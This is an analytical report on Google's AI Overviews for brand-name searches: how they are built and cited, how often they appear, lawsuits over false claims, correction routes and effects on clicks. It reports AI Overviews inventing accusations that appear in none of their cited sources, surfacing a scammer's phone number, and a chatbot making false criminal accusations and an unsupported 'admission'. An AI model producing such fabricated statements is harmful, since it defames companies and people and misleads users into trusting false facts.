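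*Google AI Overviews Decoded*, from the Spiegel Scholars Program at Northwestern University, provides a small count from outside the trade. In a "quick test" of 160 queries across four industries and four kinds of intent, AI Overviews appeared for 43 percent of all queries and 35 percent of navigational ones. The percentages are consistent with 40 queries of each kind, which would make the navigational result 14 out of 40, with a margin of error of about 15 points even if the students had picked the queries at random. The test therefore does little to confirm or correct the vendors' figures, especially when the rates were changing so quickly.

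The rough agreement between separate studies is better support. Long used his own list, SE Ranking used a list ten times as long, and DemandSphere tracked a set of keywords daily. From late September onwards, all three found AI Overviews on more than 80 percent of the brand searches they checked. Law's panel shows a lower rate, and SE Ranking's figures on search volume largely explain the difference.

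### No count yet for the right-hand column

Law made his last check for the 63-in-100 figure on 30 September, a month before anyone reported the move to the right-hand column. Rijo put the figure in the summary of his article on the new layout, next to the news that AI text was appearing "where knowledge panels sat". A quick reader could easily conclude from this that 63 of 100 brands now had an AI Overview on the right.

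No one seems to have published a count of right-hand summaries by early December, and Schwartz gave only examples. The share of brand searches with one could be close to Law's 63 percent if Google only moved existing summaries. It could also be higher, since at least one brand name, Google's own, gained a summary in the meantime.

The easiest way to find out would be for Law to rerun his panel and record which column each summary appears in, though the new design makes this harder than it was in September. Software that checks only the main column for summaries would miss the new combined box and record a sudden fall, while software that looks for the label would count every such box, however little generated text it shows. Until the tracking firms explain how they count these boxes, a rise or fall in their brand figures after October 2026 may reflect a change in the software and not in Google's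 results.

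## Where the text and its sources come from

Google hasn't explained how it builds the new brand panel, but it has described how AI Overviews work in general. Its most detailed documents are *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) and *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026). A search for "zillow" can illustrate each step of the process.

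### From a typed name to a finished panel

Before showing an AI Overview, Google wants high confidence in the quality of the answer and expects the summary to add something to the ordinary results. It tries to avoid "data voids", searches for which the web has little good information. A search for an obscure company with one thin website could be a data void, unlike a search for Zillow.

The quality condition suggests that Google makes at least part of its decision about whether to show a summary after the text is written. The November document also covers checks that Google runs before it shows a response. If a finished draft can fail these checks, that would help explain why SE Ranking saw summaries appear and disappear for the same names. This is a guess, since Google hasn't made the connection.

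The next step is an ordinary search. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's description of it. Google checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then gives the model snippets from those pages "as a basis for the overview". The results for "zillow" begin with Zillow's own site, so Zillow's wording is probably among the first things the model receives. A page is eligible only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet from it, and if the site is included in the generative AI features in Search Console.

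This method is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes from pages Google has just looked up, so it doesn't have to rely only on its training. For example, Zillow's chief executive took over in August 2024, and a model trained before then would name his predecessor unless it had newer pages to work from.

The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for site owners gives the example of a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, where the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google hasn't published the extra queries for any company name. For "zillow", they could plausibly cover what the company does, who runs it and how accurate its price estimates are. Fan-out probably matters more for a bare name than for a full question, because a name alone gives the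 model little indication of what to write about.

Gemini then writes the text. It works alongside Google's ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, so a fact in the summary may come from the Knowledge Graph as well as from a web page. Google announced a newer model for Search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, on 12 November 2026 (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). AI Overviews use it for the hardest questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). A search for just a company name is unlikely to be one of those, so another Gemini model probably still writes most brand summaries.

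Google says the model writes its response from the results it found "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information". Google calls this corroboration. A link therefore leads to a page that supports a statement, which isn't necessarily the page the statement came from.

Google doesn't necessarily display every supporting link, so a page may well have shaped the text without getting a visible link. Google weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. It can show the links as small icons in the text, grouped cards or an expandable row.

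### Stored facts and generated text

These steps account for the prose in the panel, but not for Apple's store rating or the rows of founders. Google's guide partly explains these additions, since AI responses can include product listings and details of local businesses. Companies can supply this information through Merchant Center, Google's service for shop and product data, or through a Business Profile.

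Google hasn't said where each part of the brand panel comes from. The origins in this table are inferences from what the parts look like.

| Part of the panel | Example | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Store rating, badge, delivery, returns, payment | Apple | shopping data |
| Category label | "Real estate company" for Zillow | Knowledge Graph |
| Founders and executives | Apple, Zillow | Knowledge Graph |
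| Customer service number | Apple | Knowledge Graph or the company's site |
| Opening sentence and the text behind "Show more" | Apple | Gemini |
| Exact date with a citation | Coca-Cola | unclear |

The shopping details are the most likely to come from a database, since shops and review services supply such information as data. The source of the founders' names is a little less certain. Southern reported in August that Google's AI can now build custom layouts inside AI Overviews, so a neat row with a label no longer proves that its contents came from a database.

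The origin of the Coca-Cola date row is the hardest to determine. The row looks like a stored fact, but it has a citation, while Rijo mentions no source for the founders or executives in the other panels. It could be a database entry with its source attached, or a fact that the model took from a page and Google displayed as a row.

### Following the Coca-Cola panel to its sources

The "coca cola" panel in Schwartz's November report has both kinds of content. The sentence about Pemberton's invention of the "globally iconic" drink in Atlanta in 1886 cites Wikipedia.

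The sentence makes at least five claims about the drink, covering its type, fame, year, inventor and place. A reader who follows the link has to search a long Wikipedia article for each one. The article is a natural place to check the year, inventor and city. But "globally iconic" probably didn't come from Wikipedia, whose style guide lists "iconic" among the words of praise that editors should avoid. The model may have taken the phrase from another page it retrieved or picked up this kind of wording in training.

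The rest of the sentence may not have come from Wikipedia either. Pemberton's story appears on so many websites that Gemini could very likely generate it without a search. Google's systems could then have picked Wikipedia as a page that supports it. The panel would look the same either way, so the link doesn't show whether the text came from Wikipedia.

The date row gives 8 May 1886 and links to the Library of Congress's site. That is the traditional date of Coca-Cola's first sale, at a pharmacy in Atlanta, not of its invention. Someone who reads the row together with the sentence could easily make the small mistake of thinking that Pemberton invented the drink on 8 May. This could happen even if both citations are sound, because the panel combines facts about different events from two sources.

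The two sources shown for this part of the panel are a volunteer-written encyclopedia and a national library, neither of which belongs to the Coca-Cola Company.

### The outside sites that Google cites

That is fairly typical of large brands. 日高 gives the citation figures from Law's panel of 100 brands. Law had the source lists for 57 summaries. The figures exclude each brand's own site.

| Outside site | Share of the 57 summaries | Summaries that cite it |
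|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72% | 41 |
| YouTube | 39% | 22 |
| LinkedIn | 23% | 13 |
| Yahoo Finance | 16% | 9 |
| Facebook | 11% | 6 |

Law found 63 summaries on 30 September, so six source lists are missing. Wikipedia's share of all 63 would be 65 percent if none of those six cited it and 75 percent if all of them did, so it ranks first by a clear margin either way.

The percentages in the table are shares of summaries, not citations, and they add up to about 160 because one summary can cite several sites. Suppose each of the 57 summaries had ten links, and 41 of the summaries linked to Wikipedia once. Wikipedia would then appear in 72 percent of the summaries but receive only 41 of 570 links, or about 7 percent. Both figures would be correct, so a marketer could make Wikipedia seem dominant or marginal by choosing which one to report.

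At the end of September, competitors rarely appeared in summaries for a very large brand's name alone. Law had the full text of 58 summaries, and only two named a competitor. In the 57 source lists, he confirmed only one site owned by a competitor. Chris Long, whom Deda quotes, warned that "Competitors can influence what AI says about your company". That is possible, and smaller companies may be more exposed, particularly in fields such as business software, where rivals publish many pages comparing their own products with other companies'. Law's data can't show whether smaller companies are more exposed, because his list consists of famous brands.

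### Which of the company's own pages appear

SE Ranking counted citations instead of summaries and included the brands' own sites. According to Deda, 40.5 percent of all citations in its American sample went to pages the brand manages. The company's website received 33.8 percent, app store listings 4 percent and its Google Business Profile 2.7 percent.

Another 20.8 percent went to places where a company can publish or respond. Social and video platforms, mostly YouTube, received 18.1 percent, and review sites received 2.7 percent. Deda adds these to the first group and concludes that about 61 percent of citations come from platforms that brands "manage or take part in". The total is accurate, but it makes companies seem more in control than they are. An unhappy customer can post a YouTube video about a company, and customers write the reviews that companies reply to. The 40.5 percent is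 a better measure of how often Google cites something the company put online.

In a small test, the Spiegel Scholars Program found a similar share, with brand-controlled properties making up 47 percent of the sources. The test covered several kinds of search, so the agreement is only approximate. SE Ranking found that brands' own websites received a larger share of citations in Germany than in the United States.

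The summaries cite a wider range of pages within a company's site than the ordinary results do. Homepages made up 71.1 percent of brand-site links in the top ten organic results, but only 36.8 percent of brand-site citations in the summaries. Product, service and category pages received 22.9 percent of those citations, and "About" and other company information pages received 11.7 percent. Only about a third of all citations went to the brand's site, so the homepage received roughly one in eight of all citations.

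Deda also reports that 62.2 percent of the brand pages cited in AI Overviews didn't rank in the top ten for the same search. The figure was 92.6 percent for product pages and 84.6 percent for "About" pages. A search for a bare name normally returns the company's homepage and few other pages from its site as separate results, so almost any inner page that a summary cites will be missing from the top ten. About 63 percent of the citations to brand sites went to something other than a homepage, which is close to the 62.2 percent that didn't rank. The missing rankings therefore don't necessarily mean that Google considers these pages poor.

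Query fan-out is one likely way these pages get into the summary. Zillow's "About" page is unlikely to outrank the homepage in a search for "zillow", but it may be among the best results for a question about who founded the company. If the model also searches for that question, it can cite the page even if the page doesn't rank for "zillow". Some of the pages may also have ranked just below tenth place for the name itself. SE Ranking compared the citations only with the results for the original search, so its percentages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

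Citation shares also count a link that supports the whole description of a company the same as one that supports only its phone number, so the 33.8 percent for company websites doesn't mean that a third of the text came from them. To measure how much did, someone would have to compare the summaries sentence by sentence with the pages they cite, and even a close match in wording wouldn't be conclusive when the same facts appear on hundreds of sites.

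### How the sources differ from a knowledge panel's

Wikipedia is the clearest link between the old panel and the new one. It was an early source for the Knowledge Graph, and more summaries now cite it than any other outside site. The Knowledge Graph is also still in use, since Gemini works with it. If a company's old panel began with a description from Wikipedia, the facts in the new one may have barely changed.

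The role of the company's own site has changed more. A knowledge panel linked to the official site but took its content from a database. Now Google retrieves the company's pages to write the description, and it cites product and "About" pages that few people searching for the name would have seen before.

The use of social media has changed in a similar way. Knowledge panels linked to a company's profiles on sites such as Facebook so that people could visit them. An AI Overview can cite a page on YouTube, LinkedIn or Facebook to support a statement about the company, and the page's author may have no connection to the company.

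A stored fact normally stays the same for everyone until Google updates the entry. The sources of an AI Overview can change from one day to the next, because they depend on which pages Google retrieves and which links it displays.

### Why two people may see different sources

In *How Stable Are AI Citations?*, Makosiewicz and Guan (2026) tracked about 37,500 citations daily for 20 days across five AI tools, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's own. Between 50 and 83 percent of the citations were gone the next day, depending on the tool, but about three-quarters of those returned within the 20 days.

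For a list of ten sources, this would mean that five to eight of today's links are missing tomorrow, though only one or two of them stay away for the whole period. The links shown at any moment are therefore a selection from a larger pool. Two colleagues who look up the same company a day apart can get noticeably different lists even if the company, its website and its ranking haven't changed.

Some sources are cited much more consistently than others. Citations that had lasted at least eight days before dropping out came back in 96 to 99 percent of cases, while 34 to 41 percent of those that had appeared for only one day never returned. Google's tools tended to cite a page for longer if it ranked well, had search traffic and had a title that answered the question.

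A company's homepage usually ranks first for the company's name, so it should be one of the steadier sources in a brand summary, as should a long-established Wikipedia article. Turnover is probably greatest among the videos, news stories and inner pages further down the list. This is an inference from searches in general, because Makosiewicz and Guan didn't limit their study to bare brand names. Their ranges also cover all five tools, so the rate for AI Overviews alone could be anywhere within them.

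The study compared different days and did not compare what different people saw, but there are reasons to expect the sources to vary within a single day too. Google considers the desktop or mobile layout when choosing which links to display, so a phone and a laptop may show different ones. Someone who continues from the summary into AI Mode may also see other sources. Google wrote in 2025 that AI Mode would probably give different responses and links for the same query because it used more advanced models and newer techniques.

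For this reason, Law's count of 41 summaries that link to Wikipedia is more reliable as a total than as a list of brands. On another day, a few of the 41 might have lost the link and a few of the other 16 might have gained it, but the total would have changed little. A company that checks only its own name, and only once, doesn't get the benefit of this averaging. Makosiewicz and Guan suggest counting the number of days in the last seven on which a page appeared.

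Law and SE Ranking collected their figures before Google added Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) quotes Robby Stein, a Google vice president, who said the model improved query fan-out and connected people to "a broader range of helpful links than before". If that also applies to brand summaries, the share of citations that go to homepages and Wikipedia may have fallen since then.

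Such a fall would be hard to attribute to the model, though, because Google introduced the model two days into a core update, a broad revision of the systems that rank ordinary results. Schwartz objected to the timing because Google describes its AI features as directly integrated with those ranking systems. A company whose cited sources changed in mid-November can't easily tell whether Google ranked the pages differently or the new model searched for different ones.

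## Errors, criticism and what a company can do

Companies usually object to Google's summaries of them because the text is false, accurate but unflattering, or out of date. Each problem calls for a different response, and courts have so far dealt mainly with false statements.

Outdated text is often the easiest error to fix. Schwartz blamed his own neglected website for the outdated part of his company's description, and an old service page that nobody deleted can have the same effect. A change of chief executive is harder, because the predecessor's name remains in news stories that the company can't edit.

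### The "Reputation" section

On 2 December, Schwartz reported that the summaries for brand names sometimes mentioned "mixed opinions", criticism or unwelcome recent news. He quoted Jonas Sickler, who had noticed Google showing "Reputation" sections more often. Sickler said these sections tend to pick out unfavourable material when a brand has had "a surge of bad press or customer complaints".

Sickler's examples included the fashion chain Zara. Schwartz's article also has screenshots for the sportswear brand Lululemon and for Search Engine Roundtable itself. Google's own name is also among the examples, so the company apparently hasn't exempted itself.

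If Sickler is right about the surges, a short run of problems can end up in a company's general description. A retailer with a good record might have one Christmas of late deliveries and find them in its summary in January. The summary could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about what ordering from that retailer is normally like. A newspaper story about the same problem has a date, which shows readers how old it is. Google hasn't said how long a complaint stays in a "Reputation" section.

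Schwartz remembered the early summaries as "overly positive" and wondered whether the models had become more confident about including criticism. It seems at least as likely that Google decided to include it, since a recurring section on reputation looks like a design choice. The praise hasn't disappeared. The Coca-Cola panel called the drink "globally iconic" only a month earlier.

Sickler's "more frequently lately" is an impression, and nobody seems to have counted these sections. Earlier, in March, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on a related question in *Google’s AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand*. An analysis of hundreds of millions of prompts found that AI Overviews were 44 percent more likely than ChatGPT to be negative about a brand.

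That figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how common negative text is. It would be the same if AI Overviews were negative 1.44 percent of the time and ChatGPT 1 percent, or if the rates were 28.8 percent and 20 percent. The study also came out six months before the summaries became common on searches for a company's name alone.

### Who should describe a company

In a comment that Deda quotes, Chris Long argued that the problem goes beyond bad reviews, because people now see Google's account of a brand before they visit its website. He said marketers had thought of branded search as "fully safe ground" and now had to look at it much more closely.

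Since 2012, knowledge panels have also described companies to searchers before they clicked anything, often in Wikipedia's words. But the panels mostly listed facts such as the founders and the headquarters, and rarely covered whether customers were happy. An AI Overview can cover that, and the answer can appear next to the company's own link.

That may be an improvement for the person searching. Someone who searches for a shop before placing a first order has good reason to want to know about late deliveries or refused refunds, which the shop's own website is unlikely to mention. Review sites and news stories had this information before, but people had to scroll down or search again to find it.

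A company is the best source for its own phone number, products and opening hours, but few people would trust its opinion of its own customer service. The November layout suits this fairly well because it puts the company's own result beside a description the company didn't write.

There is still a valid objection to Google as the author. Readers can judge how much the writer of a newspaper article or customer review knows, but Google's model combines many such sources into one calm paragraph, in which a dozen angry reviews may carry as much weight as a court judgment. Companies have a strong case for asking that the paragraph be accurate and proportionate, though little claim to write it themselves.

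### Claims that appear in none of the cited pages

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes what happened, based on the company's complaint. Former customers said they had searched Google and read that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government body had ever sued the company.

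According to the complaint, the AI Overview cited many sources, but none of them contained its claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes one customer's case from March 2025. The customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had told them that the information was false.

A group of Munich publishers had a similar experience in January 2026. Someone searched for the name of their online shop, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered "yes", described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and then advised readers on what to do.

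The Regional Court of Munich I (2026) traced at least part of this to one of the main sources, a law firm's article that warned about a different company and didn't mention the publishers. Google's model had apparently attributed one company's misconduct to another, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

Links offer little protection against this kind of mistake. A reader who opened the law firm's article would have noticed the problem, but most people have no reason to check a clear answer that comes with a source. The mistake is also hard for the company to anticipate, because no page on the web contains the false sentence.

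Both examples come from lawsuits, so they show how bad an error can be but not how common errors are. No one seems to have published an error rate for AI Overviews on company names alone. A study to measure it would need verified facts about each company and would have to repeat each search, because the text changes. It would also have to check the citations, since a correct sentence can cite an irrelevant source.

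#### Customer service numbers

A wrong phone number can do more immediate harm than a wrong founding date. Rijo noted that the new panel for Apple includes a customer service number. People can call it without visiting Apple's site and may then give account or card details to whoever answers.

Scammers can exploit this by publishing their own number next to a well-known company's name on many minor websites and waiting for a search system to pick it up. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a man trying to reach the cruise line Royal Caribbean had called a number from an AI Overview and given his card details to a scammer.

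That case predates the brand panel and doesn't show that the panel has the same weakness. The number for Apple may come from the Knowledge Graph, and if so, a planted web page would be less likely to affect it. But Google hasn't said where the numbers come from. A company should call the number shown for it to check that it's right, and should publish the correct number as ordinary text on a contact page that's easy to find.

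### What the Munich court decided

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted the publishers an interim injunction, a quick order that doesn't wait for a full trial. The order forbids Google from repeating eight statements about the parent company and seven about a subsidiary. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court didn't limit the order to Germany.

The outcome of the case depended on whose statement the AI Overview was. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an interference and someone who only contributes to it. Courts had long treated ordinary search engines as contributors. Search engines normally have to act only after someone reports a violation that is obvious at first glance, because they can't investigate every page they link to.

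Google asked for the same treatment. It argued that its summary displayed other people's information and that nobody had shown it an obvious violation. The court disagreed and held Google directly liable, for several connected reasons:

- The summary had its own wording and structure. It began by affirming the accusation, sorted the details under headings and ended with advice.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
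- Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, which it can't do for the truth of a stranger's web page.
- People can use a search engine perfectly well without AI Overviews, so liability for them doesn't threaten search itself.

The judges also reasoned that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some work to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the cited websites, because those sites had never made the statements.

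Google also argued in court, as it has in the United States, that readers know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. A publisher is liable for such a headline if it makes a complete statement on its own. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

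#### What the ruling leaves out

The court repeated that companies must generally accept true statements of fact, even damaging ones, a rule that matters for "Reputation" sections. The publishers lost on two points. They couldn't stop Google from connecting them with a debt collection firm, because working with one isn't shameful in itself and they hadn't shown that the claim was false. They also couldn't prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw but the summary didn't contain. A company whose summary is accurate but badly balanced would therefore have a difficult case.

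Google cited negative reviews of the publishers, but the court held that reviews by unknown users didn't prove what they alleged. A summary that states as fact that a company ignores its customers could therefore be risky for Google in Germany. Reporting that some customers complain of slow replies would probably be safer, as long as such complaints exist.

Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal and that the ruling wasn't final. A spokesperson said that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". Even if that is right, it doesn't excuse the inaccurate answers and does little to help the companies they describe.

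The search in this case was also for a company's name plus "scam", not the name alone. The reasoning seems to cover the brand panel too, because the panel presents a finished description in Google's own words, but no court has yet had to decide that.

### A different answer in Berlin

Four days later, the Regional Court of Berlin II took a more favourable view of Google's role and rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. It reasoned that users understand the text as a summary of other websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the German law firm Grünecker, compares the decisions.

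The decisions don't directly conflict, since the Berlin case concerned commercial law and the Munich case concerned false statements that damage a reputation. But they describe the same kind of text in incompatible ways. Grünecker thinks the Berlin view is closer to how AI search works and worries that strict liability would lead to excessive removals.

That view is most convincing when the summary accurately reports what its sources contain. It fits the Munich case poorly, because readers who assume that the text summarises other websites will also assume that the accusation came from one of them, when it did not.

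The most useful part of the Munich decision for companies may be Google's duty to check a summary after a complaint. The judges thought this duty might reasonably begin only when someone reports a problem. Google then has to compare the summary with its sources, even if the violation isn't obvious. Grünecker suggests this could matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

### Lawsuits in the United States

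American courts haven't reached the central question in the two best-known cases against Google. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. A letter served with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and the company later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

Google tried to move the case to a federal court. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back because Google had asked too late. The 30-day period had begun with the March letter, and Google didn't file until 9 June. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed the company.

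The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones about AI. The company appears not to be a public figure. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The company also seems to have evidence of specific lost business.

The activist Robert Starbuck has to meet that harder test. He sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements from August to October 2025, many of them false accusations of serious crimes. Google doesn't argue that they are true. His complaint is about Google's chatbots, not AI Overviews, but the legal questions overlap.

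On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The judge didn't find Google liable, because at this stage a Delaware court has to accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether success is possible. The court also didn't have to decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed this for the purposes of its request.

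According to Starbuck, Google's AI "admitted" to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. The judge applied a low standard and let the allegation stand because it might be true. The AI's statement is very weak evidence, since a language model has no access to such a figure unless someone has connected it to usage records, and it can easily produce a false one.

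Adams also considered Starbuck's warnings to Google. Starbuck had posted publicly about false statements in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. A company in a similar position should keep dated copies of everything it sends, because a warning that Google ignored may later help show what Google knew.

The legal effect of disclaimers is still unsettled. Adams contrasted Starbuck's case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in 2025. The Georgia court had evidence about which warnings the user saw, while the Delaware court had none yet. The legal news service Mealey's (2026), in *Google*, reported in January that Google was also relying on disclaimers in a federal case in Illinois about AI Overviews, arguing that because of them, ordinary users wouldn't believe that the summaries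 convey facts.

That position is awkward for Google, which offers the summaries as a quick way to get key information. The argument may still succeed in court, where the exact wording and position of a warning can matter a great deal. It should be harder to make for the new brand panel, where the AI text appears among store ratings and founders' names that readers are meant to take as facts.

Google may also have less legal protection in the United States for AI Overviews than for ordinary results. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates, a question the Delaware decision didn't settle.

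### Correcting a knowledge panel

Google has a fairly clear procedure for the older panels. A company representative signs in to a Google account, searches for the company's name and selects the link to claim the panel. Google then asks for proof of identity, typically a sign-in to one of the company's official accounts, such as its YouTube channel or Search Console. The representative can then select a fact and suggest a change, preferably with a public page that supports it. Google reviews the suggestion and may reject it.

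People who haven't claimed a panel can still send feedback about it. Claiming mainly tells Google that the suggestion comes from the company itself.

Google hasn't said whether claiming a knowledge panel gives a company any control over the new panel. A correction could well change the rows listing founders and executives, which probably still come from the Knowledge Graph. Whether it would fix the prose is less certain, because Gemini could still generate a false sentence after the database entry is corrected. Suggesting a correction is free, so a company with a claimed panel may as well try.

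### Correcting an AI Overview

The first step is to save the evidence, because the text may be different tomorrow. A useful record includes the exact search, the date, the device, the full text behind "Show more" and every cited page. The Munich publishers had e-mails with copies of the two summaries and a printout of a later results page. They needed this evidence because Google wouldn't concede in court that the summaries had appeared.

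The quickest way to report a mistake is the feedback button under the summary. A company can describe the error there, but this doesn't start a formal correction process like the one for knowledge panels. The button makes sense for a small mistake and as a first step for a large one.

If the AI Overview cites a page on the company's own site that is wrong or out of date, the company can correct the page and ask Google through Search Console to crawl it again. If the mistake is on Wikipedia, a representative should explain it on the article's discussion page, with an independent source, and let other editors make the change. A news site or directory may correct a factual error on request.

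Correcting the cited page won't always change the summary, because the error may have begun elsewhere. If the page doesn't contain the false claim, as in the Munich and Wolf River cases, there is nothing to correct. A clear statement on the company's own site, for example that it has no connection with a similarly named firm, may help in such cases.

Firms that sell monitoring tools also offer plenty of advice. Deda recommends keeping the homepage, product pages and "About" pages clear and current, which is sensible whether or not it changes the summary. There is less reason to add special files or code meant to make a site easier for AI to use, because Google says in its guide for site owners that AI Overviews don't require them.

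#### Legal requests in practice

For a serious false statement, a company can send Google a legal removal request. The Munich judgment includes a rare dated account of one:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | The publishers found the false summaries |
| 2 February | Their lawyers wrote to Google; Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that e-mail address and pointed to an online form |
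| After that reply | The lawyers sent the complaint again through the form |
| 10 February | A search still produced a similar summary |
| 24 February | Google asked for more information |
| 23 April | The court held a hearing |
| 28 May | The court issued the injunction |

The summaries changed during these months, and later versions included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. Google argued that these changes made an order unnecessary. The court disagreed because the old claims could return, and Google had given the publishers no binding promise that they wouldn't.

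The sequence suggests that a company should use the online form from the start and explain exactly why each sentence is false. Google complained in court that the publishers hadn't done so. Showing that the cited pages don't support the claim would also help, since the Munich judges expected Google to compare the two.

### Keeping pages out of AI Overviews

A company can also stop Google from using the company's pages in AI Overviews, but Google's long-standing controls for this also restrict those pages in ordinary results.

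| Control | Effect on AI Overviews | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| `data-nosnippet` on a passage | Google can't use that passage | the passage can't appear in the description under the link |
| `max-snippet` on a page | limits how much text Google can use | the same limit applies to the description |
| `nosnippet` on a page | Google can't use the page's text | the link loses its description |
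| `noindex` on a page | Google can't use the page | the page disappears from the results |

Another control, Google-Extended, covers the use of a site's content for Gemini outside Search but doesn't keep pages out of AI Overviews.

Publishers had long objected to having to choose between AI Overviews and a normal search result. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of the AI features. Google's rules now also refer to a separate Search Console setting that determines whether a site is included in generative AI features.

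Using the setting may have a downside, though the evidence is thin. DesignRush, a marketing news site, reported that publishers who opt out might lose their place in Top Stories, the block of news links in the results, and that Google wouldn't say whether the two were connected. This would matter mainly to news publishers. Other companies could test the setting on a less important site before using it on their main one.

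A company that dislikes its brand summary can use these controls to stop Google from using its pages, but Google can still write about the company. In SE Ranking's American sample, about a third of the citations went to the brand's own website. Without those pages, Google would have to rely more on Wikipedia, YouTube and other sources. `data-nosnippet` is the most useful control here because it can hide a single misleading passage, such as an old price list kept for reference, and leave the rest of the company's content available.

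## Clicks, advertising and how the effect could be measured

Nobody seems to have published a count of clicks on companies' links before and after the summaries moved. In early November, Rijo wrote that no one outside Google knew whether the new layout changed how many people click through to a brand's website, and this still appears true a month later.

There is good evidence about AI Overviews on non-brand searches. Most of it covers searches for questions rather than company names, and summaries shown above the results rather than beside them.

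### Clicks on ordinary searches

According to Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), an AI Overview lowers the click-through rate of the first organic result by 58 percent. The firm compared desktop rates for 300,000 keywords in December 2023, before AI Overviews, and December 2025. Half of the keywords had an AI Overview. The rest were informational keywords without one, which Ahrefs used to estimate how far clicks would have fallen anyway.

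The estimated loss is smaller further down the page. Ahrefs puts it at 50.8 percent for the second result, 32.6 percent for the fifth and 19.4 percent for the tenth.

In its press release, Ahrefs also says that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that once went to top-ranking websites. That overstates the finding, because the estimate applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Google chooses which searches get one, so the two halves of the sample may have changed differently for reasons unrelated to the Overviews.

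In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary about 1 percent of the time.

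Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since people search for different things on pages with and without them. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some summaries had probably appeared or disappeared by then.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January or February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google's normal page, and a third group got AI Mode. More than 95 percent of the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

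On searches that triggered an AI Overview, the control group clicked organic links 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 in the group that couldn't see the summaries. The summaries therefore reduced these clicks by about 38 percent. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension had no other effect. The reduction is 39.8 percent in a revised version of the paper from June, according to PPC Land.

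Part of the gap between 38 and 58 percent arises because the studies counted different clicks. Ahrefs' 58 percent covers only the first result, while the experiment's 38 percent covers all organic links. For summaries placed at the top of the page, Agarwal and Sen recorded 0.23 clicks per search on the first result with the summary hidden and 0.12 with it visible, a reduction of about 48 percent, which is closer to Ahrefs' estimate.

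### Whether the position matters

More than 80 percent of the summaries in the experiment were at the top of the page. The others had no measurable effect on clicks.

| Position of the AI Overview | Organic clicks per search, summary visible | Organic clicks per search, summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If the same were true of brand searches, the move would have made little difference to any company whose summary was already below its own link.

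But Google decided where each summary appeared, and Agarwal and Sen warn that the two rows may reflect different kinds of search. Their figures support this, since even with the summaries hidden, people clicked more often on searches in the lower row (0.69 times, compared with 0.60 in the upper row).

The right-hand column also differs from both positions. A summary at the top of the main column can reduce clicks by giving people the answer, and it also pushes the links down the page. The extension removed both effects at once, because hiding a summary also moved the links up, so the experiment can't show how much each effect matters.

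The new brand panel doesn't push any links down, but it starts level with the company's own result and people can see it without scrolling. If AI Overviews reduce clicks mainly by displacing links, the panel should do almost no harm, but if they do so mainly by answering questions, it could still reduce visits to the company's site, as long as people read it.

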